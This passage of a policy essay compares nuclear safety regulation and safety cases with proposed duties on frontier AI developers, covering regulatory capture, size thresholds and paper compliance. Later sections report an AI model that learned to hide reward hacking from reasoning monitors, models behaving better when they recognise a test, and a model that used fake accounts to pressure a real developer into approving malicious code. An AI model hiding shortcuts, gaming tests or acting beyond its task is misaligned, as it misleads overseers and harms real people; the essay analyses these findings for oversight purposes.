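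The vagueness of "reasonable" in ALARA did make it harder to design new kinds of reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July 2026 that their designers "are trying to hit a moving target", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). They have to decide how much shielding to install before they know how much the NRC will consider reasonable. A company that builds a familiar reactor can copy the shielding from the last one, and existing plants settled their ALARA procedures years ago, so the vagueness mainly hurts newcomers.

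The NRC proposed a separate reform of reactor licensing on the same day it proposed to drop ALARA, and called the licensing reform its most significant in years. Inspectors would concentrate on the systems that matter most to safety, and applicants would have more freedom to choose their methods of analysis and use new fuels. The agency said advanced designs "challenge the boundaries of existing regulations". Mike Franovich, the incoming head of its research office, called regulating by exemption "inherently inefficient".

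These statements show what regulators now blame for holding reactors back, but they don't measure what did. The NRC was also under a presidential order to help expand nuclear power. But the order had condemned ALARA, so the agency had no obvious reason to understate ALARA's role, and it still thought licensing needed much broader reform.

### How an AI safeguard could outlive its usefulness

A reasonableness duty on AI developers could become rigid, as licensing did, if inspectors relied on a list of accepted safeguards. Suppose a regulator accepts a classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons. It stops 95 percent of dangerous requests at first but only 40 percent two years later, because users have shared ways around it. The developer's engineers have a new monitor that costs the same and stops 90 percent in trials.

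After a disaster, a developer that kept the classifier can show that it used an accepted safeguard, while one that switched to the monitor has to defend its own judgment. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer the classifier, even though the monitor is better for everyone else. The developer could run both, but it would have to pay for both, and the list of safeguards that no careful company dares to remove would keep growing.

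Keeping old safeguards out of habit would do more harm in AI than in radiation protection, because an AI developer's old filter may no longer protect against harm. A concrete wall blocks about as much radiation after 30 years as it did on the first day, so a plant that keeps its old shielding mostly loses money or misses an improvement.

The NRC's reform illustrates how slowly official standards change. President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider ALARA in May 2025, and it plans to publish the final rule in February 2027, 21 months later. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow more than fiftyfold in 21 months.

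The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of misuse fell as fast, an attack that takes $13,000 of computing today would take $1,000 in a year and about $77 the year after. A safeguard that worked because few criminals could afford the attack would then fail even if nobody found a way around it.

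### Why software might stay flexible

Developers can revise AI safeguards far more cheaply than utilities can rebuild a reactor. A developer could run its old classifier and its new monitor on the same requests for a week, compare what they caught, and switch every customer overnight. A utility can't compare two containment buildings this way. The developer also doesn't need a license for the experiment, so it can collect the kind of evidence that NuScale's reviewers wanted.

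A duty of degree is also less rigid than a fixed list of tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED that the company had doubts about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, partly because "all these precise tests would be too rigid" and would soon be out of date. But SB 1047 also contained a duty to take reasonable care, so a law can combine a flexible duty with rigid tests.

The usual answer is to let regulators revise the details. Anthropic asked for that when it endorsed California's later law, SB 53, and Anderljung and colleagues had already called for standards that officials could update quickly. This helps only if officials keep up. An engineer can replace a filter in a day, but the old one may still officially count as proof of good practice until an agency finishes its consultation.

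A better rule would have each listed safeguard expire after, say, six months unless developers showed that it still worked. At METR's rate, models would be able to complete tasks roughly three times as long by then. Developers could also replace a listed safeguard without asking permission, as long as the new one did at least as well on a current test. Devanney recommends a similar approach for nuclear construction, "test the weld, not the welder", based on South Korean shipyards that inspect the finished work rather than the procedure. An inspector of AI safeguards would measure how many attacks they stopped and leave their design to the developer.

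The test would need new attacks each time, because developers could otherwise tune their safeguards to the old ones. Safeguards that depend on a model's training are harder to replace, since changing them may mean retraining it. For those, a fixed standard during each training run is probably worth the loss of flexibility.

### Fixed costs and established firms

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. A small developer needs someone to write the safety case, run the tests and answer the inspector, just as a large one does.

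| Developer's yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% |

The first company would hardly notice the cost, while the last would probably close or sell itself to a competitor.

European data protection law shows that regulation can favor large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018, these websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17 percent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category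 that regulators watched most closely.

The effect on newcomers may have been larger. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some developers of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, but probably not half of all would-be newcomers.

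These results are a reason for caution about laws that cover companies of every size, but a duty on frontier developers would cover a highly concentrated market. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Spending $10 million on compliance would add 2 percent to a $500 million training budget, and a company that couldn't afford that probably couldn't have competed at the frontier anyway.

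The published estimates are smaller still, though they cover less demanding rules. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the proposed AI Act, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Even €330,000 is less than 0.1% of a $500 million training budget. The estimate concerned high-risk uses such as hiring software, and a startup selling that software could find €330,000 a serious expense.

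Large firms might gain more from helping to write the standard than from being able to afford it. Regulators need the leading developers' advice because those developers know the most, and the developers will recommend safeguards that they already have. If the leader has spent $40 million on a monitoring system and the regulator requires that system, every competitor has to buy or build one. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic backed SB 1047, a bill that would have governed it, after legislators made changes that the company had helped to bring about.

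Established firms can also grow comfortable with expensive rules. Devanney cites the cleanup of the former weapons site at Hanford, Washington, which employs 8,000 people and costs $2.5 billion a year, although he says the radiation there is within the normal background range. The contractors have little reason to ask whether the work is necessary.

British law partly protects against this. HSE tells its inspectors to disregard whether a company can afford a measure, so an inspector can't require a safeguard from everybody just because the richest developer has bought it. But a small company with a very dangerous model isn't held to a lower standard because it has less money. That seems right for catastrophic risk, since a pandemic would kill as many people whether it began with a startup's model or Google's.

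### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

The argument about whether safety rules protect incumbents intensified on November 30, 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to conduct risk assessments, undergo outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies. A company would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days and that the government could block a model's training as well as its release.

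David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company has steered regulation to serve itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the many small custom models businesses now use could not support them. He has made the charge for over a year. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

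Sacks's most specific complaint is about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

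Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. SB 53, for example, requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, according to 404 Media. Amodei also thinks that AI tends to concentrate economic power even without regulation, because it takes so much computing to train and run.

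Sacks also argues that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed training its next model by six weeks, and it already observes a 14-day version of the waiting period (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). But a company that waits alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

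Sacks is persuasive about the 10^25 threshold but less so about the November proposals. A waiting period and a power to block training would mainly restrict the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and would not delay a startup that tunes a small model for accountants. According to Parekh, Amodei also prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities to limits on research computing as a way to slow the frontier.

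The plan could also help Anthropic in a subtler way, because if every frontier developer has to wait 75 days, the leader keeps its lead and a competitor can't catch up by taking a risk that the leader refused. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A rule that serves its author's interests can still be good, but Anthropic's stake in this one is a strong reason for somebody else to write it.

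Safety advocates attacked the October draft from the opposite side. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Hashim thought the draft read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and that Anthropic promised to revise it after the backlash. Both criticisms could be true, since a bill could burden startups while leaving the leading developers fairly free, which would be close to a textbook case of regulatory capture.

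One of Amodei's November principles would make regulatory capture harder. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with safety regulation. A large developer that helped write an easy standard and met it could then still be sued. It would also have less reason to keep a safeguard that no longer worked, because following the official list would not be a complete defense.

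### Covering only the largest developers

The simplest remedy for entrenchment is to apply the duty only to large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor this and would choose those companies by their yearly spending on AI research or computing. They think the alternative, a threshold based on the computing used to train each model, goes out of date too quickly.

OpenAI's o1 models are their main example. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will also cover companies far from the frontier, and regulators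 will be distracted from the most dangerous models by those companies' paperwork.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training. Developers often restart failed training runs and use one model to produce data for another. If a law didn't settle whether to count that computation, companies could keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them to find out. A company's annual spending is much easier to check. A rule that applies to companies can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the systems that keep models secure.

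Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no products could train a frontier model but would escape a revenue threshold.

But any exemption based on size assumes that small companies can't build dangerous models, and that becomes less true every year. Suppose the cost of training a model with given abilities falls by two-thirds a year. A dangerous model that costs $900 million today would cost $300 million next year and $100 million the year after. A duty that starts at $500 million of yearly spending would cover the first company to build such a model but not those that build one later. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models for this reason, especially those that users can download and modify.

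A regulator could cover the largest developers automatically and cover a smaller one only if its model showed dangerous skills in a test. The regulator could run a short version of the test at its own expense. A model adapted to process invoices would not show such skills, so the company that adapted it would have no further duties. This would answer most of Sacks's objection about custom models. A startup whose model did show dangerous skills would face heavy costs, but the risk from its model would justify them.

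### Developers outside the duty

Strict rules for one source of danger can push people toward a worse one. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 3 for natural gas and 25 for coal, mostly because of air pollution. Getting another 20 percent of US electricity from nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if it replaced coal, or about 2,000 if it replaced gas. ALARA is little to blame for these deaths because it added little to the cost of reactors, but regulators who look only at the industry they regulate can miss harm on this scale.

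The AI equivalent of coal is a model whose developer doesn't have the duty. Suppose 100 people a year try to use leading models to plan an attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of success, for an expected one success a year. New safeguards cut the chance of success with those models to 0.1 percent, but some attackers switch to an unprotected model they can download.

| Attackers who switch | Expected successes if the downloaded model is equally capable | Expected successes if it is half as useful |
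|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The safeguards still help a great deal if few attackers switch to another model, but they help much less against determined attackers, who are the most likely to switch. Anderljung and colleagues gave this problem as one of their three main reasons for regulating frontier AI, because when a model spreads widely, people can avoid the safeguards on the original.

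The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones, so safeguards at the leading companies can keep the newest abilities from most criminals until then. In that time, software companies could fix security flaws and health agencies could prepare for new kinds of attack. The protection would then fade unless the developers of downloadable models had the duty too.

Legislators could extend the duty to developers who publish their models for download, but the effect might be severe. A company that runs its own model can screen requests, check users' identities and shut down accounts. Once it publishes the model, it can do none of this for the downloaded copies. If the model is dangerous enough, the only reasonable precaution may be not to publish it, so the duty would favor companies that keep their models private.

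This would affect American startups too. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both built on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model. Sacks said that treating such models as tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. A safety duty is a different kind of restriction, but it could also cut off startups' access to these models. Amodei replies that downloadable models only partly counteract the concentration of power, because running them still takes a lot of computing.

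A national law can also reach foreign developers who sell access to their models in the country, and domestic cloud companies that run downloaded models for customers. It can't do much about a person who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, or about a foreign laboratory that trains a model and uses it only in its own country.

The foreign laboratory matters most for the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose it is six months behind the American leaders. If the duty delays the leaders by three months, they will still reach each new level of ability first, with better safeguards. If the duty delays them by a year, the foreign laboratory, which is not bound by it, will get there first. Amodei thinks the United States can avoid this by restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking a safety agreement with it. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors,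 so his company has an interest in them.

A regulator would therefore have to subtract displaced risk from the benefit of each safeguard. It should publish its own estimate of that risk, because developers have a reason to exaggerate it. A developer could claim that its filter is pointless because criminals will just download another model. That would be true only if the other model were about as capable and the criminals could run it, and a regulator could test both conditions every few months.

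## Whether compliance would reduce risk or only document it

Even a developer that has the duty, and whose customers have no other supplier, might comply only on paper. Companies in other industries have spent years writing safety documents for equipment that wasn't safe, and nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases or ALARP reviews prevent accidents. Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI model can score better on a measure of safety without becoming safer, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Whether the duty reduced risk would therefore depend heavily on who checked the developer's claims and whether they could block a release. European law currently provides more of this checking and blocking power than the American commitments do.

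### What would count as theater

Paperwork can reduce risk, but it is safety theater if nothing in it could change what the developer does. A list of rejected safeguards, for example, makes people safer if a reviewer reads it, notices that the developer missed a cheap safeguard, and gets that safeguard installed.

Suppose a developer has already announced the release date of a model that could help with cyberattacks, and then asks its safety staff for an ALARP argument. The staff consider having people check every answer at a cost of $2 billion a year, blocking all questions about software, and delaying the release by two years, and they reject each option with a page of good reasons. They leave out a $3 million review of suspicious accounts because it might delay the release. The document has the options and reasons that an ALARP argument needs, but the staff chose the options in order to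 reject them and wrote the reasons after the decision.

Developers can also put their effort into whatever the inspector measures. If the inspector counts how many of 1,000 dangerous questions a model refuses, the developer can train the model on similar questions and raise its refusal rate from 90 to 99 percent. A criminal who words the request differently may get an answer as often as before.

One way to tell whether compliance only documents risk is to ask what the developer changed because of the analysis. The developer may rightly change nothing for a model that was already well protected. But if it changes nothing for one model after another, the analysis is probably not reducing risk.

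### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a government-commissioned inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

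The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Haddon-Cave Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

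In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that the Nimrod safety case had left 40 percent of the risks without a proper remedy, including the one that proved fatal. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to write it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

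Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was sound. An AI safety case could easily repeat the first fault by spending as many pages on rude answers as on engineered pandemics.

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had published similar criticisms in 2001, while BAE Systems was working on the Nimrod. One witness told the inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This public warning about paper compliance didn't prevent another case of it in a different industry.

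The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, and in his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave especially welcomed a new, independent authority for military airworthiness. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later considered and rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety.

An inquiry into a crash starts from a failure, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave still considers them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Nimrod crash does show that an expensive safety case can miss the most important danger, and that its readers may feel safer than they would have without it.

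### Whether safety work makes work safer

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities an organization carries out to manage safety from the prevention of injuries. They argue that these activities are mainly a performance. The activities may prevent injuries, but they also serve other purposes, so an organization can continue them even when they prevent no injuries.

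Researchers call useless safety procedures "safety clutter". RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe* reports that Australian construction companies often add safety procedures and rarely remove any. This resembles the regulatory ratchet that critics see in nuclear power, except that the companies impose much of it on themselves. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) attributes the danger to limited attention, since a supervisor filling in a duplicate form isn't checking the scaffolding. The researchers did not establish that clutter directly causes serious injuries or deaths. That would be hard to do, because careless companies might have either too much paperwork or too little.

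British practitioners make similar complaints about ALARP. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* describes a June 2026 meeting of about 30 senior people from hazardous industries and their regulators. The participants said operators increasingly take ALARP to mean "as low as the regulator will permit". Safety cases for offshore platforms now run from 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. Even so, nobody at the meeting argued for less regulation.

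The government's nuclear taskforce reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It wanted safety cases to be documents that operators use, not "a paper exercise for regulatory approval" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees British nuclear sites, is now simplifying part of its guidance to inspectors, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

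A precaution can also reduce a risk that people record while increasing one they don't. Kathryn Higley, of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a nuclear worker who enters an area with airborne radioactive material. To follow ALARA, the worker might wear full protective equipment and a respirator. The equipment slows the worker down and can cause heat stress, which could do more harm than the small radiation dose the equipment prevents.

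Suppose the respirator prevents a dose of 50 millirem. By the NRC's current figure for cancer risk, that spares the worker about a one-in-34,000 chance of fatal cancer. If the heat raises the chance of a fatal collapse by more than that, the worker would be safer without the respirator, but a manager who looks only at dose records will see an improvement. ALARA doesn't require this mistake, since a proper analysis would count the heat. People make it because they have a measurement of the worker's radiation dose but not of the risk from heat.

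There is much less evidence that safety cases or ALARP reviews improve outcomes than their popularity suggests. The best quantitative evidence for a duty of this kind is the fall in radiation doses at American reactors, which also had other causes. In Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a safety consultant recalls seeing regulation work well when a design was not accepted. Practitioners' anecdotes like this are plausible, but they can't show how often a review improves a design or how many accidents that prevents.

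### How a penalty taught a model to cheat quietly

A training run at Google was close to a laboratory demonstration of compliance on paper only. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating, or "reward hacking". A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that works only on the examples in the test. In this run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

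*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a given number of tasks at the start, 112 of them silently. If the signs of cheating are a fair guide, it took about 1,260 in the same number of tasks at the end, 459 of them silently. Cheating would then have risen by about a quarter, and a monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed about four times as many. Someone who judged by the vocabulary would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

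The reason is that the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds that score well more common. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a correct-looking answer and deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that honest attempts produce a correct-looking answer half the time and cheating always does.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
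|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty discourages open cheating, so the best strategy is to cheat without mentioning it in the written reasoning. That reasoning was a proxy, something people measure because they can't easily measure what they care about. When a penalty applies to a proxy, training favors the easiest way to improve the proxy, and leaving out a few words is easier than solving a hard problem.

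In a similar Google run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, words about cheating stayed roughly as common throughout, so the penalty probably did cause the model to stop mentioning cheating. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

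This was an experiment on a model, so it can't prove anything about companies, whose employees have consciences and can object or resign. But a developer could easily face the same choice. Suppose an inspector fines developers for every hazard they have recorded but not fully controlled. If controlling a hazard costs $20 million, a developer can save that money by leaving it out of the record. Honest staff would still record some hazards, just as the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but the records would gradually become less useful. A regulator should therefore punish concealing a hazard much more severely than recording one and failing to control it fully.

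### Models that recognize a test

Safety cases for AI rely heavily on tests, and recent models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models in a honeypot, a test that deliberately offers a chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

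If a regulator allowed a cheating rate of up to 10 percent, whether Fable 5.2 passed would depend on one sentence in the prompt. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solutions in some cases, and it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task about as readily as Opus 5.5 did. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

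The newest models may still be more honest. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a claim that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A developer would include such a result in its safety case, and it should count as some evidence of safety. It would be stronger evidence if the developer also showed that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

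Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to try to measure directly whether the model suspects it is being tested. In 43 percent of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those of Opus 5.5, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

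The missing estimate matters a great deal because audit results depend on how often a model recognizes tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks it believes are real and 0.1 percent of tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 40 percent of the tests, auditors will measure a rate of 0.64 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 95 percent, they will measure about 0.15 percent. The safety case will then show a fourfold improvement, although users will see no change.

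Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may mistake real people for part of a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

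Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the incident in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the investigators asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Following this advice would stop a developer from dismissing every bad result as a misunderstanding.

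Newer models behaved better in the test, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. If training does, a developer can reasonably claim in a safety case that risk has fallen, but if awareness does, people outside the test may be in as much danger as before.

Monitoring a model in use would partly make up for unreliable tests, but monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In an accompanying article, AISI says that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows.

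An ALARP argument can go out of date when the AI model changes. A developer might reject human review of suspicious requests because an automated monitor already catches 95 percent of them. If the next model gets past the monitor half the time, that reason no longer holds, but the document will still look sound unless someone measures the monitor's performance again.

### Criticism of AI safety cases and company frameworks

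Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think the ones sketched for frontier AI rest on weak foundations. One sketch goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A safety engineer would expect an argument connecting the two. If a model failed 50 hacking tasks, someone would still have to explain why a criminal with more time and better tools would fail too.

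They also disagree with Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments about a developer's organization and training culture matter only for weak models. They reply that the more capable a model is, the more its safety may depend on a careful organization, because people understand so little of what goes on inside it. This seems right, and the Nimrod case supports it, since Haddon-Cave traced the missed fire risk to the way people worked as well as to the aircraft's design.

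Other critics doubt safety cases as a method. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could present one convincing argument and stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that these objections apply to the narrow version used in AI, which focuses on the decision to deploy. The owners of a proper safety case keep revising it until they retire the system.

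That answer fairly describes good practice. But the Nimrod's safety case came from the established tradition that they want AI developers to learn from, and it was still a box-ticking exercise. Better foundations would help a developer that wants to find its mistakes much more than one that only wants approval.

Company frameworks draw similar criticism. If a policy never states how much risk the company will accept, as Collman and colleagues complain, it is hard to show that the company has exceeded that level. Cheng pointed out in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals contained no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. A company can meet every goal on such a list without addressing one of the main dangers.

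The developers can reply that they disclose a lot that makes them look bad. Google published the results of its own failed training run. Anthropic released its account of the Mythos 5 incident alongside AISI's independent one. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and states the assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. These disclosures are good signs, because a company that only wanted to look safe would have left out the embarrassing parts. But they are voluntary, and a company under more commercial pressure could stop making them.

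### What would make compliance real

An outside reviewer helps only if they can examine the substance. The defense company QinetiQ was nominally the Nimrod's independent adviser, but the errors still got through. AISI's work on Mythos 5 is a better example. The institute ran its own experiments, published its own conclusions, and publicly disagreed with the developer. A reviewer who never disagrees with the company may not be examining its work closely, particularly if the company chose and pays them.

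Incident reports can correct a safety argument that both the developer and the reviewer believed. Nimrod aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard the leaks as normal. By contrast, when one of UK AISI's own tests went wrong, it reported the incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was ready to resume most of the paused tests by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

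Regulators have to be careful about how they use near-miss reports. If one developer reports 40 in a year and a similar one reports none, an inspector should probably visit the second first. Hazards Forum notes that in aviation, more reports of near misses alongside fewer serious accidents can be a good sign, while a lack of reports may mean that fewer people are looking for problems.

Developers should also make claims that could be proven false. Almost any test result is consistent with "the system is acceptably safe." A developer could instead state that an outside team with 500 hours will get past the safeguards in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, and commit to switching off the affected feature if the team succeeds more often. The team should choose its own attacks and keep them secret until the test. Such a test would provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, but it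 could embarrass a developer whose safeguards don't work.

Finally, a regulator has to be able to block a release when the developer's argument for it is bad, because this gives developers a reason to improve the model. If the regulator must accept every complete document, they will just learn to write complete documents. UK AISI has the expertise to find serious faults, but it can't block a release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it writes that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes that its advice will later inform formal standards.

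The American arrangements begin to provide outside verification. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. Auditors of internal controls could also repeat the fault that Haddon-Cave found, by confirming that a company followed its procedures without checking whether those procedures make its models less dangerous. Because the commitments are voluntary, they give nobody the legal power to stop a release.

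The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has much stronger powers under the AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to it. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand that they be given access to the model. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

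The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how firmly it will use them. Developers don't need its approval before they release a model, which means a refusal may come after people have used the model for weeks, and an order to withdraw it can't recall downloaded copies. Developers also define their own risk tiers. Unless the AI Office rejects tiers so vague that no developer could fail to meet them, its experts could spend their time confirming that a developer had met a standard it wrote for itself.
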